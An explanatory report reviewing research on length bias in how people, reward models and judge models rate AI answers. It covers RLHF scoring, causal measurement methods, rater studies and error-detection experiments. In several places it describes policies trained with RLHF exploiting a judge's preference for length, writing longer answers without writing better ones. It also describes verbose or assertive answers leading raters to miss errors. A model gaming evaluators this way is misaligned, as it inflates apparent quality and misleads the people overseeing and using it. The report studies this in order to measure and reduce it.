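# Length bias in human and model judgments of AI responses

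## How AI answers are judged and what length bias means

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it is longer, when a shorter one is just as correct and has as much useful content. The judge may be a person or a computer model standing in for one. The bias matters because much of what people ask a language model (a system such as ChatGPT that writes text in reply to a prompt) has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but there is no such check for whether an explanation of inflation is clear or advice about a difficult email is good. Developers therefore show a judge two answers to the same prompt and record which one the judge picks. Those picks determine how a model ranks against its rivals and help shape the next model, so length bias can distort both the rankings and the next model.

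### Human raters, reward models and judge models

People were the first judges of AI answers. In training, developers have people read pairs of answers and choose between them, and their recorded choices are called preference data. People also judge finished models. The best-known public venue is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where a visitor sends one instruction to two anonymous models and votes for the better response. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treat the Arena as a "silver standard". It was the largest public human evaluation at the time, but they suspect that its voters attend more to surface features than to things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. It also costs too much to run every time a developer changes something.

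A reward model is a cheaper substitute for a human rater. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train the whole model on preference data so that the answers people chose score higher than those they rejected. Reward models are mainly used in training language models, which requires scores for far more answers than people could read. Developers also use them to pick the best of several sampled answers or to filter data.

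A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives written grading instructions. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, the tested model and a baseline model both answer a fixed set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a version of GPT-4 gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of those probabilities is the win rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints the prompt behind MT-Bench, another early test. Under that prompt, the judge should not let the length of the responses influence its evaluation, but it should consider "depth" and "level of detail", which are hard to supply in few words. Lambert also notes that many developers have since begun using judge models in place of reward models to create preference data for training.

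### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that turns such choices into a trained model. In outline it has three steps.

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, by having it imitate good answers.
2. They collect preference data and fit a reward model to it.
3. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the process in check.

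RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and for a while it was nearly all that developers did to a model after its initial training on internet text. Lambert describes it as one of several components today, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF still shapes a model's style and how well it matches human preferences that are hard to quantify, which are the areas length bias affects.

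Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to get a ranking out of paired comparisons. If answer A has score s(A) and answer B has score s(B), then

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. For each recorded choice, the training loss is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. A rater who picks the longer answer because it is more accurate leaves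 the same record as one who picks it because it looks thorough.

Suppose that two answers are equally good, and that the judge adds 0.3 to the score of the longer one purely for its length. The longer answer's chance of winning is then 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%, an edge too small to notice in a handful of comparisons. If the longer answer is actually worse by 0.3, the bonus cancels the difference and raises its chance of winning from 43% to 50%, so the judge can no longer tell which answer is better. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps in quality.

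| True quality of the longer answer, relative to the shorter | Wins with no length bonus | Wins with a bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 57% |
| Worse by 0.1 | 48% | 55% |
| Worse by 0.3 | 43% | 50% |
| Worse by 1 | 27% | 33% |
| Worse by 2 | 12% | 15% |

A bonus of this size will not make a terrible answer win, but it can put a slightly worse answer ahead when two answers are close in quality. Such close comparisons are probably common between two strong models.

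### Correlation and cause

The same 57% could also arise without length bias. If the judge gave no bonus for length but longer answers really were better by 0.3, the record of wins and losses would look identical. More data would not distinguish the two cases. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, however large the sample, so a feature unrelated to quality can be indistinguishable from one that is related to it.

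In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined WebGPT, a collection of human choices between answers to open-ended questions, and found that always picking the longer answer agrees with the raters 55.7% of the time. Longer answers therefore win slightly more often than they lose, but the figure doesn't show whether they win because they are longer.

Length bias is the causal claim, and Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write out the difference for reward models. The naive measurement takes the average reward of long answers and subtracts the average reward of short ones:

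E[R | long] − E[R | short]

Here R is the reward and E stands for an average. Anything else that tends to accompany length, such as better research or cleaner formatting, ends up in this number. The causal quantity compares two versions of the same answer that differ in length and in nothing else:

E[R(long version) − R(short version)]

Ordinary data does not contain both versions of an answer, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each answer to change the one attribute. But rewriting tends to have side effects, such as fixing typos even when the model was not asked to. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite each rewrite and compared the first rewrite with the second, so that both had been tidied in the same way.

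They first tested the method where the right answer was more or less known, on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative and whose output should not depend on length. As they skewed the sample so that long reviews were more often positive, the naive estimate moved with the skew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They then tested several leading reward models of the time and found much larger length effects with the naive method than with the causal one. They suggest that much of the "length bias" reported in reward models may be an artifact of naive measurement. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few models. It also depends on the rewriter being able to lengthen a text without changing what it says, and they concede that there is no ground truth for this. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a raw correlation between length and reward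 as a measure of bias.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, explain why ordinary pairs of answers cannot show whether a reward model is responding to length or to content. In their causal diagram, content and length both shape the answer that the reward model scores, and they also affect each other, because people and models that write more usually also say something different. Kim, Oh and Lee therefore lengthen or shorten an answer, use a classifier to check that its meaning has not changed, and see whether the ranking changes. If a reward model scores A above B, but scores B above a version of A with the same content and a different length, then length decided the original ranking. They flag a pair as length-biased when more than half of such rewrites reverse the ranking.

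### Useful detail and verbosity

Holding content fixed while varying length is difficult because some extra words add useful information and others don't. Suppose someone asks how to remove a stripped screw. Adding a warning about metal splinters makes the answer longer and better, whereas restating the question at the start and repeating the advice at the end makes it longer but no better. This report uses "verbosity" for words that add no information the reader needs. Which words count as verbosity depends on the reader, since a beginner needs steps that an expert will skip.

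Length therefore partly conveys an answer's quality to the judge and partly distracts from it. Singhal and colleagues, whose work is among the most critical of RLHF on this point, allow that optimizing for length may be legitimate, since longer answers may be more informative. Bu, Huo and colleagues go further in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, arguing that earlier attempts to remove length bias made reward models less accurate because they ignored the legitimate influence of length on what people prefer.

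In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treat the quality a judge model perceives as the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and does not depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, and grows with length. They used GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge, and found that three copies of the same answer pasted together lost to a single copy more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated material did substantially worse than ordinary ones. But when they asked for detailed answers, those beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones.

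This judge rewarded the information that usually comes with length, rather than length itself, at least when the padding was crude enough to spot. Fluent padding that resembles information is a harder test. The study measured information by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and unpredictable text can still contain nothing the reader needed.

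Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. Which model wrote an answer affects the judge directly, through the answer's quality, and indirectly, through its length. To remove the indirect effect, they ask what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This differs slightly from isolating length bias, which is only the effect of length that remains when useful content is equal. Setting the lengths equal risks also removing the effect of useful detail in longer answers, so the adjustment could unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are long because they contain more of it.

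Length bias can also work against longer text. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports a bias against length in automatic metrics that estimate the quality of machine translations. It separates how scores change as correct content accumulates from how they change when only the wording gets longer.

### Four claims to test

The worry about length bias in AI training is really a chain of claims:

1. Human raters favor longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing useful.
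2. Raters catch fewer of the errors in longer answers.
3. Reward models learn the raters' preference for length.
4. Training exploits that preference, so that the policy writes longer answers without writing better ones.

Favoring length and missing errors are different failings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A rater with no preference for long answers may only have time to check five facts. That rater would check all of a five-fact answer but only a quarter of a twenty-fact one. If the rater deducts one point for each error noticed, an error in the longer answer lowers its score by only a quarter of a point on average. A long answer with errors then scores too high, even though the rater gave no credit for length. A rater could also favor long answers and still check every line of them.

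A reward model does not necessarily copy its raters faithfully. Length is easier to detect in a text than accuracy, so the model may rely on length more than the raters did. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the gains of RLHF in their tests. Where a judge model supplied the preference data, the reward model may learn that model's habits instead of the human preference for length.

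Training can then turn a slight preference into a heavy one. In the standard formula for the optimum of RLHF, given by Lamparth and colleagues, the policy's probability of writing an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A length bonus of 0.3 therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.3/β). If β = 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to write either of two equally good answers, the odds become about 20 to 1 in favor of the longer one. The judge in the worked example chose the longer answer 57% of the time, but a policy fully trained on that judge's scores would write the longer of these two answers 95% of the time.

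## Whether human raters prefer longer answers

In most preference datasets, the longer answer wins more often than the shorter one, though usually by a small margin. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early version of a paper on judge models, contains the widest survey. It covers 14 public preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. The paper describes this as a tendency in human preference labels, but several of the datasets do not record people choosing between two model answers. In one, text by GPT-4 replaces the answers that people originally chose. Another takes its labels from a reward model, and a third compares answers by human experts with answers by ChatGPT. A length gap in those datasets may reflect GPT-4's or ChatGPT's writing style more than people's preferences.

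Human raters' preference for longer answers tends to be modest. In the WebGPT comparisons, always picking the longer answer agrees with the raters 55.7% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, chosen answers are on average only slightly longer than rejected ones, and concludes that length alone cannot separate the two. The preference was stronger in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual comparison of human and model judgments. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, judge models picked the longer one about 60% of the time, and people favored the longer one slightly more than the models did.

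### Adjusting for length in early RLHF

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with RLHF to summarize Reddit posts, and had people compare its summaries with the posters' own. To limit the influence of length, they used only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model still learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting statistically for length reduced the preference for its summaries over the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length mattered more in the comparison with a model that had only imitated human summaries, where it accounted for about a third of the RLHF model's lead.

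*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) adjusts for length with a logistic regression that predicts which summary wins from the ratio of the two lengths. The researchers used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. Their model's summaries averaged 132 characters before RLHF and 161 after. They concede that the method works only if the regression has captured the true relationship between length and preference.

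Even a perfect adjustment for length would not explain why raters liked the longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues point out that choosing the right length is part of the task, because a summary has to balance brevity against coverage. When their labelers scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, the RLHF model beat the model trained by imitation on all four, with an especially large lead on coverage. Some of the preference that the adjustment removed was therefore probably a reasonable preference for more complete summaries.

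### Long answers with deliberate errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether raters prefer the longer answer even when it is worse. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, with spelling mistakes, and with grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each version twice, at about 100 words and at about 50. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit the plan.

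Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States, who judged 5,280 pairings, and 20 raters with at least a master's degree, who judged a sample of 200. They call the second group experts, though the questions required no special expertise. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

| Type of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
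|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |

The crowd rated a long answer with several major errors (1025) above a short correct one (970). At those ratings, the long answer would win about 58% of the time. At the experts' ratings, it would win only about 31% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. Putting several major errors into it instead lowered its rating by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts.

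The two groups thus differed mainly in how much errors counted in their judgments. Wu and Aji describe the experts as the least length-biased of their judges, based on how often each group chose the longer text. But in the ratings, the experts penalized brevity more than the crowd did for five of the six types of answer. The expert sample is too small to show that experts care more about length, but it gives little reason to think they care less.

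None of this isolates length bias. A 50-word answer usually contains less than a 100-word answer, and Wu and Aji note that they asked judges to consider "the level of detail", among other criteria. The raters may have marked the short answers down for being incomplete, as instructed.

### Making the weaker answer the longer one

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an experiment on length itself. In its main study, 51 practicing lawyers evaluated AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each answer under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, which included completeness and depth of analysis, so the better answers were usually longer. Always picking the longer answer would have identified the better one 99.3% of the time, whereas the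 lawyers picked the better one 66.9% of the time.

Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again. The excellent answers stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of each weaker answer, which was now longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as it had been shorter before. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The share of judgments favoring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

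Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original preference into two parts. L is the advantage of being longer, and Q is the advantage that comes from everything else:

p(before) = 0.5 + Q + L

p(after) = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving for the two unknowns gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the excellent answers was associated with length, and the excellent answer would have won only 57% of the time if the lengths had been equal. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the original preference not associated with length.

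Another assumption in the model is that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. L is also not pure length bias, because an "intermediate" answer with twice as many words may contain useful analysis that the first version lacked. Still, the same lawyers had judged the same excellent documents before, and longer competing answers turned a clear majority for those documents into a minority.

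### What predicts votes in the Arena

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, left the answers as they were and tried to separate the reasons behind people's votes statistically. They drew about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, balanced across types of request. They described each answer by 29 properties. A program counted the words, and GPT-4-Turbo assessed the rest, such as friendliness, clarity, richness of information and the number of errors at three levels of severity. A regression then estimated the weight of each property:

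P(A wins) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the property, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight voters give that property, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. If A has more of one property and the answers are equal in all the others, A's chance of winning is σ(α) for that property.

Averaged across types of request, an answer with fewer severe errors than its rival, but otherwise equal, won 63% of the time. An answer with fewer moderate errors won 52% of the time, and one with fewer minor errors 49%, so voters hardly reacted to either. Length was among the three properties voters valued most in answers to requests for advice, questions of knowledge, and what Li and colleagues call communication, which covers small talk and value judgments. For advice and communication, being longer raised an answer's chances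 of winning more than having fewer severe errors did.

When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, having fewer severe errors gave an answer a 76% chance of winning. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models are. But the comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo because it also decided which answers contained errors. A voter who judged errors more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo would look insensitive to them. Four of the researchers checked a sample of the error labels and agreed with 85% of them, so the problem is limited but still present.

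### Whether raters simply want more information

All these findings might mean only that people like informative answers, which tend to be long. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that zero correlation between length and preference may be the wrong target, partly because users sometimes explicitly ask for detail.

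Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work with language models compare GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, with answers it wrote when asked to be concise or detailed. The concise answers won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%. Against GPT-4 answers of similar length, the concise answers won 29.6% of the time and the detailed ones 58.9%. Matching the lengths raised the concise answers' win rate much more than it lowered that of the detailed answers, which fell only slightly. This suggests that raters liked the detailed answers for more than their length.

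In the regressions of Li and colleagues, length kept a large weight for requests for advice even though the same equation included richness of information as a separate property. This suggests that a wish for information does not fully explain the preference for longer answers. However, GPT-4-Turbo rated richness on a coarse scale from 0 to 3, so word count may have picked up differences in information that the scale missed.

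In a second round of judging, Wu and Aji had raters score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd rated long correct answers 1056 and short correct answers 963, while the experts rated them 1180 and 1040. Neither kind of answer contained an error, and a rater who wanted more information could have credited the longer answer under helpfulness. Raters apparently took the longer answer to be more accurate as well. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general good impression influences judgments of particular qualities.

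Adding words without adding information is the cleanest way to separate the two explanations, and people seem to resist such padding fairly well. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning the human vote was −0.12, which indicates a slight dislike.

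That average covers much besides length, so it cannot be used as an estimate for length alone. The lengthened answers also added some information. In the published example, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a tiresome 41-word sentence, but the longer version adds that the exercise should last 30 minutes a day. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them more careful than a casual voter. With those reservations, the study suggests that attentive readers are not easily swayed by obvious verbosity.

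### Why raters might favor length

One explanation is that people treat length as a sign of effort or expertise. In a 1984 persuasion experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Students who would not be affected by the exam were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Those who would be affected responded more to the quality of the arguments. Paid raters judging answers to other people's questions are closer to the unaffected students. Length is also a less reliable sign of effort or expertise in AI text than in human writing, because a language model can produce an extra page with almost no effort.

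This account predicts that raters will rely on length most when they have little time or motivation to read closely. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison. Half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more, and most people need over two minutes to read 600 words. Each task reused the same three documents for three comparisons, so the lawyers did not have to read two new documents each time, but many must still have skimmed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. None of these studies randomly varied how much time raters had, so the effect of time pressure remains a plausible guess.

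Instructions are another likely cause, and one that developers can change. Raters who are told to judge coverage or level of detail will often choose the longer answer. By contrast, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, told labelers to imagine that each summary had a word budget equal to its own length, and to choose the one that used its budget better. A 100-token summary could then beat a 200-token one without covering as much. Length had no significant effect on the ratings in that project, and the researchers saw no need to adjust for it. The books project differed from the Reddit project in more than its instructions, so the comparison is not a controlled test, but it shows that a preference for longer text is not inevitable.

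Completeness is valuable because readers can skip a paragraph they do not need but cannot recover a step the writer left out. Someone unsure how much detail they need may therefore sensibly choose the longer answer, even if they leave much of it unread.

### When people prefer shorter answers

There is less evidence that people prefer shorter answers, and most of it concerns extreme differences in length. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that human raters tended to favor the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it became too large, though neither tendency was very strong. Similarly, *PARIKSHA* found that human raters' preference for the longer answer grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models they tested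 wrote poorly in some of the languages. If so, the raters were reacting to bad text rather than to length.

The lawyers' choices did not reverse in this way. In the original comparisons, the better answer was nearly always the longer one, and the lawyers picked it 64% of the time when the length gap was smallest (3 to 337 words) and 66% when it was largest (962 to 3,171 words). Yang and colleagues found no reliable trend between those extremes and suggest that the lawyers noticed which document was longer more than how much longer it was. An extra thousand words can also be useful in a legal memo, unlike in a chatbot's reply to a simple question.

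The type of request probably matters more than any fixed word limit. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the request was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and people chose the concise answer while GPT-4, as judge, chose a long-winded one. In the Arena votes that Li and colleagues analyzed, length was not among the three most valued properties for creative writing or daily tasks, where voters cared more about originality and whether the answer met the user's constraints.

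Whether ratings vary with length also depends on the quality being rated. In *EmPO* (2024), a study of empathetic replies in conversation, people rated replies on several emotional dimensions, and only some of the scores rose or fell with length. A short reply can be as comforting as a long one even if it looks less thorough.

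## Whether errors in longer answers are caught less often

The evidence on preferences does not show whether errors are also harder to catch in longer answers. The main reason to expect this is that checking takes time. Looking up one date or running one piece of code can take longer than reading the whole answer.

### A model of limited checking

Suppose the rater in the earlier example has time to check only four claims, picks them at random, and always recognizes a false claim after checking it. If an answer makes n claims and exactly one is false, the rater finds the error with probability 4/n, as long as n is at least 4.

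| Claims in the answer | Chance that the reader finds the error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 10% |

This is a toy model, and its numbers are illustrations. It rests on four assumptions:

- The reader checks the same number of claims however long the answer is.
- The reader is equally likely to check any claim.
- Checking one claim reveals nothing about the others.
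- A long answer contains no more errors than a short one.

The first assumption fails if readers spend more time on longer answers. A reader who checks 16 of 20 claims has an 80% chance of finding the error, the same as one who checks four of five. The second fails if readers know where errors cluster. If the false claim is nearly always a figure, a name or a citation, and a 20-claim answer contains only four of those, a reader who checks those four will find the error nearly every time. The third fails when extra text exposes a mistake, which can make a longer answer easier to check. A wrong total, for example, is much easier to spot when the working is shown above it.

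The fourth assumption is probably the least realistic, since every additional claim is another chance to be wrong. Suppose instead that each claim has a 5% chance of being false. A reader who checks four claims then finds at least one error 19% of the time, whether the answer makes five claims or twenty. But the chance that at least one error goes unnoticed is 5% for the five-claim answer and 56% for the twenty-claim one.

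### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

The best experiment on length and trust measured people's confidence in answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 people, of whom 179 saw explanations of different lengths. Each person read 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version was a sentence of about nine words that gave the answer and the model's level of confidence, without any reasons.

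The researchers rotated the versions so that different people saw the same question and answer with explanations of different lengths, which meant that length carried no information about whether the answer was right. People were still more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after the bare statement. The statistical support for both differences is strong. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they did not, and the ratio for short explanations against bare statements was over 100.

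The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

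This result doesn't rule out that length hides errors. People were close to guessing even with the shortest version, so their ability to spot wrong answers could hardly get worse. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The researchers also told the trivia group not to look anything up, so these readers had no checking to spread over a longer text, and the results hardly test the model of limited checking.

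Higher confidence can lead readers to accept more wrong answers even when the AUC stays the same. Suppose readers' confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves that overlap enough to give an AUC of 0.57, and readers accept any answer above a cutoff halfway between the two averages. They accept 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. If a longer explanation raises both curves by a quarter of a standard deviation, they accept 65% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. The false positive rate rises by ten points because readers are more lenient, although the errors are no harder to see. In a comparison between a long wrong answer and a short right one, only the wrong answer would benefit from this leniency.

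### Whether readers miss more errors

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested error detection directly. They gave 24 professionals 15 items from a critical-thinking test, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion by GPT-5, and asked whether the model's response was correct. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error into the conclusion but left the preceding reasoning intact. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and they were afterwards sorted into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgments, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

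| Model's response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and participants rejected it | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct, and participants accepted it | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants caught errors most often in medium-length responses, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that there may be a "sweet spot". The limited-checking model instead predicts that error detection declines steadily as responses get longer, and the results for short responses do not fit that prediction. Participants accepted about 75% of the wrong short responses and 72% of the correct ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They did slightly better with long responses, accepting 69% of the wrong ones and 80% of the correct ones.

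There are too few data to support either pattern. With seven wrong responses spread over three lengths, each length has only two or three, and the questions differ between lengths. If the medium-length responses happened to contain the most glaring errors, the results would look the same. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but with so few questions it cannot reliably separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. It also did not allow for some participants being better judges than others, so its intervals may be too narrow.

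The location of the errors also matters. The mistake was always in the conclusion and contradicted the reasoning above it, so participants only had to notice that the two did not match. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The study did not test whether people notice a false claim in the middle of a text. Even the longest response, at 150 words, was also less than half the average length of the ordinary GPT-4 answers that Hu and colleagues collected.

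Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write answers with planted errors at about 100 and about 50 words. If errors are harder to catch in longer answers, they should lower the ratings of long answers less than those of short ones. Instead, several major errors lowered the ratings of long answers more, by 66 points against 33 among crowd workers and 270 against 197 among experts. Several minor errors also lowered the ratings of long answers more among crowd workers (59 points against 18), but slightly less among experts (138 against 156). The long and short versions did not contain identical errors, and a rating reflects how much a judge minds an error as well as whether the judge noticed it. Still, these results give no sign that mistakes are harder to catch in a 100-word answer than in a 50-word one.

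In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 12 programmers questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help forum, with one answer by a person and one by the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The programmers failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time, even though they could search the web, read documentation and run the code.

The programmers had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, with two answers to each question, so they spent roughly two minutes per answer. Kabir and colleagues observed that they often missed errors that they could confirm only by running code or reading long documentation. This fits the idea that people limit how much effort they put into checking. Seven of the 12 also said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise,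 although the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it.

In the wider project, ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human answers 214, and the researchers judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers to be verbose. But they did not vary the length of an answer, so the 39% cannot be attributed to length. Participants might have missed just as many errors if the same wrong answers had been half as long.

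### Whether length is a warning sign

Readers who become more confident as an answer gets longer may have reason to become less confident. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations (statements that a language model has made up), reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than accurate ones and to vary more in length. Checking length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. One suggested reason for the extra length is that an early mistake leads to further mistakes, and the answer grows as the model builds on them.

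If that held generally, a careful reader would be more suspicious of unusually long answers. But a judge model produced the labels in this analysis, so part of the pattern could reflect how that model scores long answers. The relationship also seems to depend on the kind of question. Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to popular questions were more often verbose than its answers to unpopular ones (84% against 72%) and also more often correct (55% against 42%). They suggest that ChatGPT was trained on more material about popular topics, so it could write more about them and was more likely to be right.

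### Assertive wording as a rival explanation

Besides making more claims, long answers often sound more authoritative than short ones, and that may be what makes readers less careful. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

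| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked errors in them less than a third as often. The workers were asked to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Judging by their rates of pay, though, they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair of answers, which is little time to check two texts for seven kinds of error.

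The cautious answers were also shorter, and Hosking and colleagues think this is why they contained fewer factual errors. Length could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, at least if it matters because readers check only a few claims. If each claim is equally likely to be false, a reader who always checks four claims should find an error in a long answer at least as often as in a short one. But the crowd workers reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive. Hedged wording may also have made some correct statements look doubtful, in which case the 7.1% includes false alarms.

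Another part of the study supports the idea that people judge errors partly by their overall impression of an answer. The researchers sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less true, yet the workers marked it as containing factual errors more often. Wu and Aji's raters seemed to do the reverse when they gave long correct answers higher marks for accuracy than short correct ones. If a good impression makes people report fewer errors, and length helps create that impression, then even readers who have time to check everything could catch fewer errors in longer answers.

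Hosking and colleagues also plotted crowd workers' error marks against length, and found that workers marked factual errors more often in the shortest and longest answers than in those in between. The workers evidently still noticed errors in long answers, but we can't tell what share they missed without knowing the true error rate at each length.

Length seems to affect readers' confidence in an answer separately from tone. Steyvers and colleagues varied the two independently, using explanations of each length that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Tone had a strong effect, and length also mattered. None of these studies separated the effects of length and tone on error detection.

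### Models as checkers

Experiments on models can come closer to isolating length, because a model can read the same error in a long text and a short one without remembering the first attempt. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 scientific papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The papers averaged about 12,000 tokens and 18 images. Ten models had to list every error they could find and its location. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

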